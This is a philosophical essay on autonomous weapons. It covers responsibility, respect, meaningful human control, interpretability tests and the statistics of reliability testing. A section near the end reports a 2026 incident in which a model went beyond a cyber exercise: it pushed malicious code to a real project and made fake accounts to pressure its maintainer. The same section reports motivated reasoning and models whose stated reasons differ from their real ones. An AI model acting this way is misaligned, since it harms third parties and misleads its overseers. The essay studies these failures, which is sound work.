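Nobody objects that a rifle has no reasons for firing, because the soldier holding it has reasons. The philosopher Michael Robillard thinks something similar is true of autonomous weapons. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he criticises Robert Sparrow, as well as Purves and colleagues, for assuming that a weapon could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. He thinks a weapon must be either a real agent, which would have responsibilities and perhaps rights, or a set of human decisions in physical form. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he adds that a decision procedure is morally the same whether software or an office full of workers carries it out. If the weapon is not an agent, the reasons that matter belong to the people who designed and deployed it.

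Suppose a commander sends a weapon into a valley to destroy the armed trucks that have been shelling a village. She has a good reason to attack trucks of that kind, but the weapon picks which trucks to hit. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, sees little moral difference between this and ordinary artillery, whose crew also cannot know which enemy soldier a shell will kill.

But unlike a shell, a weapon with a classifier sorts the people it might hit. If it fires at an armed truck because the truck is on a dirt track, its choice matches the commander's reason only by luck, and it may also fire at a farmer who drives up the track. Robillard's answer is most convincing when the commander knows what the weapon responds to and would herself accept that as a reason to fire.

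Robillard's choice between an agent and an institution may also leave out a third possibility, something that makes choices but isn't responsible for them. A trained attack dog picks out a person to bite, and it is neither an institution nor responsible for what it does. The handler is responsible, as Robillard could reply, but this doesn't show that the dog makes no choices. A weapon might also make limited choices without being a moral agent.

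### Motive and permission

In 1991 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend. He needs to know about the war, the factory and the children, and he can't learn about them by examining his own motives.

T. M. Scanlon developed a similar view in his 2008 book "Moral Dimensions". He separates whether an act is permissible from what it means, which depends on the person's reasons for doing it. On this view, the racist soldier of the original argument does nothing impermissible when he shoots a lawful target, but we have reason to think badly of him and to blame him for his hatred.

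Leveringhaus describes a wider division among theories of killing in war. Agent-centred theories, which go back to Aquinas, focus on the intentions of whoever uses force. Target-centred theories are concerned with whether the person targeted has become liable to attack, for example by being responsible for an unjust threat. If a target-centred theory is correct, a machine-gunner firing on a village is liable to attack whether a conscientious soldier, a racist or a machine shoots him.

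This is a serious problem for Purves and colleagues, because their argument begins with a requirement to decide for the right reasons. Defending the doctrine of double effect, which Thomson's example was meant to undermine, would not be enough, because that doctrine only forbids certain aims and a weapon without aims cannot break it. They need the stronger claim that a permissible killing requires a good reason in the killer's mind.

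Scanlon does allow motives to matter indirectly. A soldier who hates the enemy is more likely to shoot prisoners, which is a good reason not to deploy him. For a weapon, the equivalent worry is that it will attack the wrong people, so better engineering could address it. Scanlon also thinks people have reason to care about the meaning of what others do to them. The later objections build on this idea and concern what it means for an army to send a machine to kill someone.

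Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, considers four arguments that a targeting decision is always flawed if a machine makes it, and finds none convincing. She does not want this worry to distract people from problems she considers more important. James Simpson (not the Simpson who wrote with Müller) concludes in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that there is very good reason to think the argument of Purves and colleagues unsound.

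### Who answers for the deaths?

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's war crimes, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. He thinks waging war is wrong unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

The responsibility gap is a separate objection from the one about reasons. A commander could accept full responsibility for a weapon, and even go to prison for its mistakes, but the weapon would still have no reason for killing. The racist soldier kills for bad reasons, though a court can try him. The responsibility gap also matters most when something goes wrong. As Skerker and colleagues recount, Purves and Jenkins found it mysterious why anyone would need to be accountable for a weapon's mistakes if it never made any.

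Many philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that arguments like Sparrow's wrongly assume that commanders have no control over whether the weapons cause harm. Wood (2024) thinks that in almost all cases someone is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. Leveringhaus adds that anyone who deploys an unpredictable weapon knows it might do something unforeseen, and is responsible for taking that risk. He also points out that states can pay for harm they did not order. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot civilians.

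Robillard argues that if nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. A reader of his post replied that it may still be impossible in practice to work out how much each person is to blame, because so many people contribute to a weapon's decision. This is a better worry than the original one, but it applies to other weapons too. People apparently made the final decision to strike the school at Minab, and nine months later the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

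### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, makes a different objection, which greater accuracy would not remove. He draws on Nagel's idea that an attack should express an attitude to its target. He thinks that soldiers who apply the rule of distinction acknowledge the humanity of the people they might attack, because they allow that each may have a right to be left alone. When a machine picks the target, he argues, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

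This version works only if the machine does the killing, as Sparrow recognises. If the weapon is a tool, the attitude that matters is the launching officer's. She may be no less respectful than an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there. If the weapon were a full moral agent, it could respect its targets itself. The argument therefore applies only to weapons between these two, and Sparrow grants that some planned autonomous weapons will probably have no agency.

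Sparrow therefore offers a weaker version of the argument, in which the weapon is only a means of killing, but a disrespectful one. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime because of what it expresses, even though it does not hurt him. Conventions help determine what counts as mutilation, and Sparrow thinks they also help determine which ways of killing are disrespectful. He cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill people, and interprets this hostility as a belief that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. On this view, the means of killing that the officer chose is the whole autonomous weapon, so it makes no difference that a piloted helicopter could fire the same missile.

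As Skerker and colleagues explain, Jenkins and Purves answered Sparrow in *Robots and Respect* (2016) by arguing that autonomous weapons could fit Nagel's principles better than conventional warfare does. Nagel objected to attacking an army through the civilians around it, and a weapon that never hit civilians would avoid this. Skerker and colleagues also note that an autonomous weapon need not be cruel to its victims, as poison gas and similar weapons are.

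In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow doubts that suffering can distinguish forbidden weapons from permitted ones, because permitted weapons also cause terrible suffering. Leveringhaus similarly wonders whether bleeding to death from a gunshot is less cruel than being poisoned. If they are right, a weapon may be evil for some reason other than the suffering it causes, but it does not follow that choosing targets by machine is such a reason.

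The objection is also fragile because it appeals to convention. If people got used to autonomous weapons, as Simpson and Müller expect, using them might no longer express disrespect, so an army could weaken the objection by using the weapons until people got used to them. It is unclear whose conventions count if the people under attack disagree with the people surveyed. Sparrow admits that the case is weaker than critics might prefer, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons. He compares the campaign for a ban to the one against chemical weapons, which many people once considered a legitimate way to fight.

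### The rights soldiers give up

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins try to explain the disrespect in a way that doesn't depend on public opinion. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other if they follow the rules, whichever side is in the right. They explain this permission as a kind of contract between soldiers:

1. People ordinarily have a right not to be attacked.
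2. Soldiers who enlist give up part of this right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and gain permission to attack them in return.
3. Only someone who can bear duties can hold such a permission, because it involves choosing whether to use it.
4. Bearing duties requires an appreciation of the value of human life.
5. An autonomous weapon cannot appreciate this.
6. Therefore soldiers have not given autonomous weapons permission to attack them, and an officer who sends one against them violates their rights.

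Skerker and colleagues think this contract describes what soldiers take on when they enlist, though no soldier signs it. They compare the officer to an accountant, whose permission to see a client's financial records does not allow him to send them to another firm. Similarly, they argue, an officer's permission to attack enemy soldiers does not allow her to hand the job to a machine.

They support step 5 by arguing that one must value one's own life before one can understand what someone else's life is worth to him. People learn this by caring about projects, failing at some of them and realising that they will die. A weapon could log everything it had done without caring about any of it. Skerker and colleagues even place it below the sociopath in this respect, because he at least values his own life.

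Purves and Jenkins co-wrote the earlier argument about right reasons. Here they grant that it can support either side. They also accept that its success depends on whether soldiers in battle are required to act for the right reasons, and on how to interpret that requirement.

The contract avoids both difficulties because it depends on the soldier's capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. A soldier who fires out of anger but could have cared about his victim seems to keep his permission. Trained dogs, children and sadistic sociopaths never had that permission. Young's comparison of motives therefore does not count against this version.

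Skerker and colleagues also use the contract to answer Robillard. They argue that even if a weapon only carries out its designers' instructions, soldiers have no contract with the designers. If they did, the enemy could presumably attack a retired engineer who had worked on a military aircraft thirty years earlier.

The argument has important limits. Skerker and colleagues do not try to prove that combatants are moral equals, and say they aim to explain why people find these weapons grotesque rather than to convince sceptics. Many philosophers think that soldiers fighting an unjust war have no moral right to kill the defenders. If they are right, opposing soldiers do not share a mutual permission to kill, and the objection to machines cannot be that they lack it. Skerker and colleagues also leave aside conscripts, who did not choose to enlist.

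The argument also does not cover every autonomous weapon. Skerker and colleagues grant that a simple one is not an agent, so the officer who uses it does the killing. This probably exempts a drone that hunts for armed trucks with an image classifier. Their objection is to future weapons that could recognise surrender and follow the rules of war as well as soldiers do. To the possible criticism that such a weapon would have to understand the value of life, they reply that it could match soldiers by making fewer factual and practical mistakes, even if its moral judgement were worse or absent.

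That reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why, if a crude weapon is only the officer's tool, better sensors and software would turn it into someone else to whom she hands over the killing. Purves and colleagues faced the same problem with the smart landmine.

### The chance to hold fire

Leveringhaus makes a more modest objection, first proposed in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016). He accepts that the weapons carry out their programmers' decisions, and he does not think that using them violates an enemy soldier's rights or dignity. He worries that nobody can change the decision to kill at the last moment. Once a weapon has picked its target, it carries out its programming, whereas soldiers sometimes refuse to fire out of pity or mercy, even under orders.

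Paul Scharre's team made this kind of choice when nobody suggested shooting the girl with the goats. An engineer could program a weapon never to shoot children, which would also have spared her, but someone would have to foresee each kind of case. Leveringhaus argues that mercy can be right even when nobody has a claim to it. But a person who can change a decision at the last moment can also change it for the worse, by firing in panic or anger despite an order to wait.

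Because no right is at stake, Leveringhaus allows that saving enough lives could justify losing this chance to reconsider. He sets a high bar, and thinks defenders of the weapons must show that the weapons meet it.

### Do the critics idealise soldiers?

The lawyer Heller (2023) argues that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons rests on the idea that the weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. In his view, cognitive biases and negative emotions make people poor at following the law of war, especially in combat. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, quote his conclusion that when it comes to obeying this law, "humans are the problem, not the solution". Heller also complains that objections of principle would forbid autonomous weapons even if they reduced civilian casualties.

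Schwarz and Renic say that no criticism they know of depends on soldiers being mostly good. They say the law of war is meant for flawed human beings, who can understand what it means to kill and take responsibility for it. They accuse Heller of idealising the machines instead. He cites a company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, and a figure of nearly 95% for detecting weapons. The second figure comes from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Even if both figures are correct, we can infer little from them about a target list, since the classifier in the earlier example had 95% accuracy but only 16% precision.

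Heller (2025) replied to Schwarz and Renic, and to another critic, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a title that suggests he had not changed his mind.

Heller's charge has some force against the argument about right reasons, because the contrast between a conscientious soldier and a weapon is much weaker if most real soldiers are not conscientious. The charge has less force against Skerker and colleagues, who require only that soldiers be capable of acting for moral reasons. His complaint about casualties applies to an absolute prohibition, but Purves and colleagues accept that saving lives could outweigh their objection.

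Schwarz and Renic also describe a problem for anyone who puts great weight on human capacity. They cite a report that an officer using software like Maven could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The officer can appreciate the value of each life but has little time to do so. An army could therefore satisfy the contract's requirement while giving the people on the list little of what the requirement was supposed to protect.

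### Which objections survive a more accurate weapon?

Suppose a weapon made fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaced. Only some of the objections would become weaker:

| Objection | If the weapon errs less than soldiers | What else could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can answer for its mistakes | Applies to fewer deaths, and to none if it never errs | Commanders are responsible for deploying it |
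| It cannot act for the right reasons | Survives | Motives do not affect permissibility, or soldiers' motives are bad enough |
| It cannot respect the people it kills | Survives | It is only a tool, or it is a full moral agent |
| Using it expresses disrespect by convention | Survives | The convention changes |
| Soldiers have not given it permission | Survives | It is only a tool, or there is no such contract |
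| It cannot reconsider and show mercy | Survives, but saving enough lives outweighs it | Human soldiers rarely have the chance to reconsider either |

Sparrow also questions whether it is enough for a weapon to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. If a soldier negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants, it would be no excuse that other soldiers usually kill three. An army can reasonably demand that no soldier do this, even though some will, but it would deploy the machine knowing that it will sometimes break the rules. People who live near the fighting might choose the more accurate weapon, but Sparrow doesn't think this justifies using it. He regards their consent as coerced, since the army threatens them either way.

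The remaining objections must still be weighed against the lives a better weapon would save. In the earlier example, the more accurate weapon killed the same 180 lawful targets as the soldiers, but 15 fewer people who were not lawful targets. The objections about reasons, respect and permission mostly concern the 180, whom the soldiers would have killed anyway, while the benefit goes to the 15, whom nobody should have killed. Skerker and colleagues do not say which should matter more. The 180 may have a real complaint about how they die, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh the complaint the 15 would have about being killed.

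## Can a learned system respond to reasons, and could anyone tell?

Most of the objections that would still apply to a more accurate weapon assume that the weapon does not understand what it is doing. Whether that is true depends on what understanding requires. Some philosophers think it requires consciousness, others think beliefs and desires are enough, and a third group requires only that a system respond reliably to the relevant facts. An image classifier and a large language model differ so much that one could meet a requirement that the other fails.

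### Does understanding take consciousness?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies", after the imaginary beings in philosophy that function exactly like people but experience nothing. Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, and must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Someone who has been hurt seems to know something about injury that isn't in a medical textbook, and this is part of why a wounded man's pain matters to a soldier who could shoot him.

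*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) makes the best recent case against this view. Semler notes that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although nobody can imagine what an octopus feels. Semler also describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason why its lack of feeling should excuse it.

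Véliz could answer that people who worry about octopuses have at least felt pain themselves. Semler admits that the claim is partly speculative, because nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, but says the argument at least shifts the burden of proof to those who think moral understanding requires consciousness. Even if that is fair in academic debate, it is less obvious that doubters should have to prove their case when a government proposes to let a machine kill people.

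Hardly anyone thinks a truck classifier is conscious. Whether language models are conscious is more disputed, and the descriptions they produce of themselves are poor evidence. They learned from text in which people describe their experiences, so they would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not they had experiences.

### Beliefs and desires without feelings

Someone who packs a passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to believe this. Semler points out that the main theories of belief do not mention feelings. On one theory, a belief is an internal state that represents a fact. On another, it is a state with the right causes and effects. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held, roughly, that someone has a belief if attributing it makes good sense of their behavior. Many philosophers similarly define desire as whatever combines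 with belief to produce action.

The classifier may contain numbers that rise whenever a gun is in the picture, and on a generous reading these represent the gun. But the classifier cannot use them to consider whether the gun is broken or whose it is. Many philosophers expect anything that has concepts to be able to recombine them, as a person who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. The classifier also has nothing like a desire, since it would give the truck the same score if its output went to a spreadsheet instead of a missile.

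A language model can easily recombine ideas. When it works as an agent, with a goal and software tools, it chooses steps that serve the goal and tries others when those fail. Such a model is a serious candidate for having beliefs and desires, on a theory that defines them by what they do. But a desire should persist when circumstances change, and a model that defends the wounded in one conversation may ignore them in the next.

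### The right pattern of sensitivity

In their influential 1998 theory of responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish recognising reasons from reacting to them. A drinker who knows why he should stop but doesn't stop recognises the reasons without reacting to them. Semler divides the ability to respond to reasons into three parts. A moral agent must notice morally relevant features, treat them as counting for or against an action, and change its decision when they change. Moral understanding requires further abilities, which Semler takes from a list by the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

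The truck classifier fails almost everything on Hills's list. It may detect a gun, but it doesn't treat the gun as a reason for anything, and a white flag on the bonnet matters only if it happens to affect the score. Language models do well on the list, at least in conversation, but only an experiment can settle whether their actions change when the reasons change.

### The tracking condition

A weapon that understands nothing may still belong to a larger system that responds to reasons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) apply Fischer and Ravizza's theory to people and machines working together. They were trying to define "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats had adopted without agreeing on what it required.

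Their account has two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, its outcomes must always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. Having a human "in the loop" does not by itself satisfy either condition, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on.

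Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy trucks that are shelling a village. If the crews surrender, she no longer has that reason to attack them. A weapon that recognises surrender and stops would respond to this change. So would a simpler weapon that a lookout can recall by radio, because the lookout can recognise the surrender instead. A weapon that flies on and that nobody can recall fails the condition of responding to reasons, even if an officer approved the attack a minute earlier.

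The strike on the school at Minab shows how a system can fail to respond to a reason even when many people are part of it. The officers who approved the strike would presumably have cared that the site was a school, but what some analysts reportedly knew about it never reached the people and programs that needed the information.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a system can track its users' immediate reasons impeccably but fail to track more distant ones. A drone might follow an order to destroy every armed truck by nightfall even though the war's purpose, protecting the village, now calls for a truce. The problem is worse if a commander wants revenge, because a weapon that carries out her wishes responds to her motive but not to anything that justifies the attack. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* relays an argument that the tracking condition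 must therefore concern reasons that really do justify an action. But if those reasons are the same for everyone, responding to them doesn't show who controls the weapon, and the tracing condition would have to show that instead.

Purves and colleagues could accept all of this and still object that the part of the system that picks out a person to kill has no reasons for doing so. Anyone who thinks the weapon is only a tool would reply that this part doesn't need reasons.

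*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes the tracking condition to require that a system be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the relevant reasons. On this reading, a system does not meet the condition if nobody can establish that it responds to those reasons, a practical consequence that both sides can accept. A record of correct decisions cannot establish this. Kant's shopkeeper always charges fair prices, but to discover his reason, someone would have to make cheating profitable and see what he does.

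### Heat maps and the tests they failed

Engineers often start examining an image classifier with a heat map, which colours the pixels that influenced the score most. The simplest method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and gives the strongest colours to the pixels with the largest effects. If the map highlights the gun but not the road, the classifier may be detecting guns, but the map alone does not establish this.

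In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that explained the network's decisions should then have changed drastically. The simplest maps did change, but those from some popular methods looked much the same because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Such a map would outline a gun even if the network had learned nothing about guns.

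Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested whether the maps help people find shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they trained networks on images with planted shortcuts. The explanations did little to help users find a shortcut they did not already suspect, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to shortcuts that the network did not use.

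Maps based on tiny changes can also miss features that the classifier relies on. Suppose that either a gun or a dirt track alone is enough to push the score to 0.99. When both are in the image, slightly changing either one hardly moves the score, so both could stay dark on the map.

### Swapping one feature at a time

A more direct method is to change only one thing in the image and see whether the label changes. Suppose engineers test two classifiers on 200 images of trucks, half of them armed. Classifier A responds only to what looks like a gun. Tarpaulins hide the guns on five of the armed trucks, and five of the unarmed trucks carry pipes that look like guns. Classifier B responds only to the road. Five of the armed trucks are on paved roads, and five of the unarmed trucks are on dirt tracks.

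Each classifier finds 95 of the 100 armed trucks and wrongly flags five of the others, so they have the same accuracy, the same false positive rate and the same precision. The engineers then edit the pictures. They first put every truck on the opposite kind of road. Then they go back to the originals and erase the 95 visible guns:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original 200 images | 190 | 190 |
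| Labels that change when the road changes | 0 | 200 |
| Correct after the road changes | 190 | 10 |
| Labels that change when the 95 guns disappear | 95 | 0 |

The road makes no difference to whether a truck is armed, so an ideal classifier would ignore the first edit and respond to the second.

Real networks usually mix cues, so it is better to compare their scores than their labels. Suppose a third classifier computes z = 3 × gun + 2 × track − 2.5, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and converts z to a score with the logistic function. An armed truck scores 0.92 on a dirt track and 0.62 on a paved road, while an unarmed one scores 0.38 and 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, changing the road never changes a label, so the classifier looks as good as A. If an officer lowers the threshold to 0.3 to catch more trucks, the classifier labels every unarmed truck on a dirt track a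 target.

The swap test has limits. Clumsy editing can leave a visible seam, and the network may react to the seam instead of the road. Engineers also test only the features they think of. And some reasons don't appear in the image. Classifier A passed the swap test, but it would still flag the villagers who keep a gun to protect themselves from thieves, because the image doesn't show what the gun is for. That is the fact that matters most, and someone or something else in the system has to supply it.

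Models that accept text as well as images can receive such facts. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested the tracking condition on such models, using a driving problem where a car is stuck behind a cyclist and must cross a double solid line to overtake. They varied the time before an oncoming vehicle would arrive, whether another car was waiting behind, and how long the car had been stuck. They also compared the models' decisions with and without a list of human reasons, such as safety and fairness, in the instructions.

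Giving the models a list of reasons moved their decisions closer to what experts recommended, but the models responded unevenly to the different circumstances. The result is encouraging, though it comes from a single traffic scenario. It is also hard to tell whether a model that changed its decision was responding to the reasons or just following the instructions as it interpreted them.

### Training a network to ignore the road

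Once engineers know about a shortcut, they can try to train it away. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark the parts of an input that should not matter, and added a term to the training penalty:

new penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × (sum of squared slopes at the marked pixels)

The slope at a pixel is how much the network's output changes when that pixel changes slightly, and λ sets how heavily the network is penalized for relying on the marked pixels. If annotators mark the road, the network can lower its penalty only by finding the answer elsewhere. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues added grey patches to the corners of images of handwritten digits. The shade of each patch revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network did badly on the test, while one trained to ignore the corners did far better.

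They also had a method for cases where nobody knows what to mark. They trained one network, then a second that was penalised for using whatever the first had relied on, and penalised each further network for using what the earlier ones had relied on. An expert can then compare the rules the networks learned and choose the one that makes sense.

The penalty controls the effect of slight changes at the marked pixels, but replacing dirt with asphalt is a larger change, so a swap test is still worth doing afterwards. Marking pixels also cannot remove a shortcut on the truck itself, such as its colour, without hiding part of the truck.

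Removing a cue can also discard real evidence. If armed trucks near the front keep to dirt tracks, a sensible analyst would take the road into account. The road helps the analyst guess whether there is a gun under the tarpaulin, but it does nothing to make the truck a lawful target. An engineer who wants the network to use the road only as evidence of a gun needs to know how strongly it should count, and that may change from one valley to the next.

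### Tracing causes inside the network

Researchers can also intervene inside a network. Suppose a network gives a picture of a truck with a gun a score of 0.94 for "armed", and the same picture without the gun 0.10. The researchers run the second picture again, but replace the values of one group of internal units with the values those units had for the first picture. If the score rises to 0.80, that group carries most of the gun's effect. Repeating this for other groups gives a rough route from the pixels to the score. If that route starts from units that respond to road texture, the researchers have found a shortcut without having to guess it beforehand.

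Researchers now do similar work on language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model from the AI company Anthropic added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. It had apparently learned to explain addition by a different method from the one it used.

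The tracing takes a lot of work and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Networks can also have several routes to the same answer, so blocking one may not change the answer much, even if the network normally uses that route.

### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

A truck classifier outputs a score without reasons, but a language model can write a convincing paragraph about distinction and proportionality for every target it recommends. Officers would find that paragraph more useful than a score alone, provided it reflects what produced the recommendation.

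In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) checked this with a kind of feature swap. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, and a model might mention a consideration more often when it takes several steps to work through than when it is a hint the model can simply follow.

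More recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model had described its targets as part of the simulation.

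The full paper on the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether that belief explained the attack. When a long task overflows a model's working memory, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue from each version, with simulated tools, or asked it about the situation.

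The model's answers changed as they should. After about four additions, most of its answers were that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in only three of 25.

In this experiment, an explicit prohibition stopped the model far more often than the facts that made the prohibition sensible did. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model recognised the reason but did not react to it. It behaved much like Purves and colleagues' sociopathic soldier, who spares people because he likes following orders.

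A milder explanation is that the question about harm may have led the model to consider something it would otherwise have overlooked. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. Failing to consider the victim is different from considering him and attacking anyway, although the harm to him is the same.

The reasons Mythos 5 did give were often bad. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so this person could not be a stranger. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated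 reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they knew too little about the training to confirm it.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the wording of the question, and it was clear in only three models when they were asked just whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its alignment, so it is hard to know how it would behave outside one. The experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks, and a model that recommends targets might behave differently.

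Given this finding, an officer can't assume that a targeting model's recommendations will follow its answers to questions about the law of war. The finding also suggests a safeguard, in which a separate copy of the model answers the question about harm and other software blocks the action whenever the answer is yes. The system as a whole can then respond to a reason that the acting model ignores. This works only if the answers are right, and without the added statements Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer.

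### From passing a test to understanding

A swap test can reveal a failure before it happens. With an afternoon of image editing, engineers could find evidence that Classifier B would fail in another province, despite its 95% accuracy. If none of 200 suitable swaps changes a label, engineers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of similar swaps would, since 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This estimate applies only to similar swaps, so it does not cover a new sensor or a feature that nobody thought to swap.

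How much such tests reveal about understanding depends on which theory of understanding is correct. If understanding is the right pattern of sensitivity to reasons, every successful swap is direct evidence of it, though moral reasons are so varied that engineers could test only a small sample. If understanding requires beliefs and desires, tracing causes inside the network would also help, because it could show whether the same internal state guides both a model's statements about a wounded man and its actions toward him. The results for Mythos 5 count against understanding on either theory, at least for that model in that task.

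If understanding requires consciousness, no swap could show whether a system understands, because a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but isn't conscious, would pass every test that a person passes. Two weapons could then be equally reliable, and both hold fire on the same man on a stretcher, even though only one of them understood why.

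## What evidence would justify trusting such a system with lethal force?

An army that wants to use a targeting system has to show that the system rarely attacks the wrong people, whether or not the system understands why they are wrong. The obvious way is to test it, but a test without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. A system that attacks wrongly in one of every 500 trials on average has about an 82% chance of getting through 100 trials without a mistake.

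### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system errs with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The chance that n trials all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see a clean record can rule out any value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

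(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

If the system makes even one error, testers need many more trials. The chance of at most one error in n trials, at an error rate of p, is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% when np is about 4.74. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 4,740 trials if there is one error, and about 6,300 if there are two. They also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because if they keep testing until the results look good enough, their confidence will be lower than 95%.

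Even a system that meets the standard can easily fail to prove it:

| True error rate | Chance of 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% |

A developer who wants a three-in-four chance of passing at the first attempt needs a system about ten times better than the standard.

How low the error rate should be is partly a moral question. Simpson and Müller's example required a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, and demonstrating that would take a test on about 30,000 harmless vehicles with no false alarms. A classifier can process 30,000 stored images quickly, but an army can't fire thousands of missiles to test them, so most trials have to use recorded or simulated data. Such trials test recognition but leave out the crew, the radio links and the enemy.

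### Why war is hard to rehearse

Images from the same drone flight share the same light, camera and vehicles, so they are not independent trials. Suppose testers have 3,000 images, 100 from each of 30 flights. If errors on the same flight have a correlation of r, the images are worth roughly this many independent trials:

effective number = 3,000 / (1 + 99r)

With r = 0.2, that is about 144 trials, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 2%. The classifier that failed only under a low sun is an extreme case. On its first nineteen mornings it judged 19,000 farmers correctly, which seems to put its error rate below 1 in 6,000, but its true average was 5%. Testers who counted mornings instead of farmers would have correctly concluded only that it fails on fewer than about 15% of mornings.

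Trials also have to match the mix of conditions in which the army will use the system. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call this mix the operational profile. They measure reliability as the probability that the classifier mislabels an input drawn at random from it. Suppose a classifier errs once in 1,000 times in clear weather and once in 20 in snow. If testers fly only in clear weather and a fifth of the war takes place in snow, the error rate in use is

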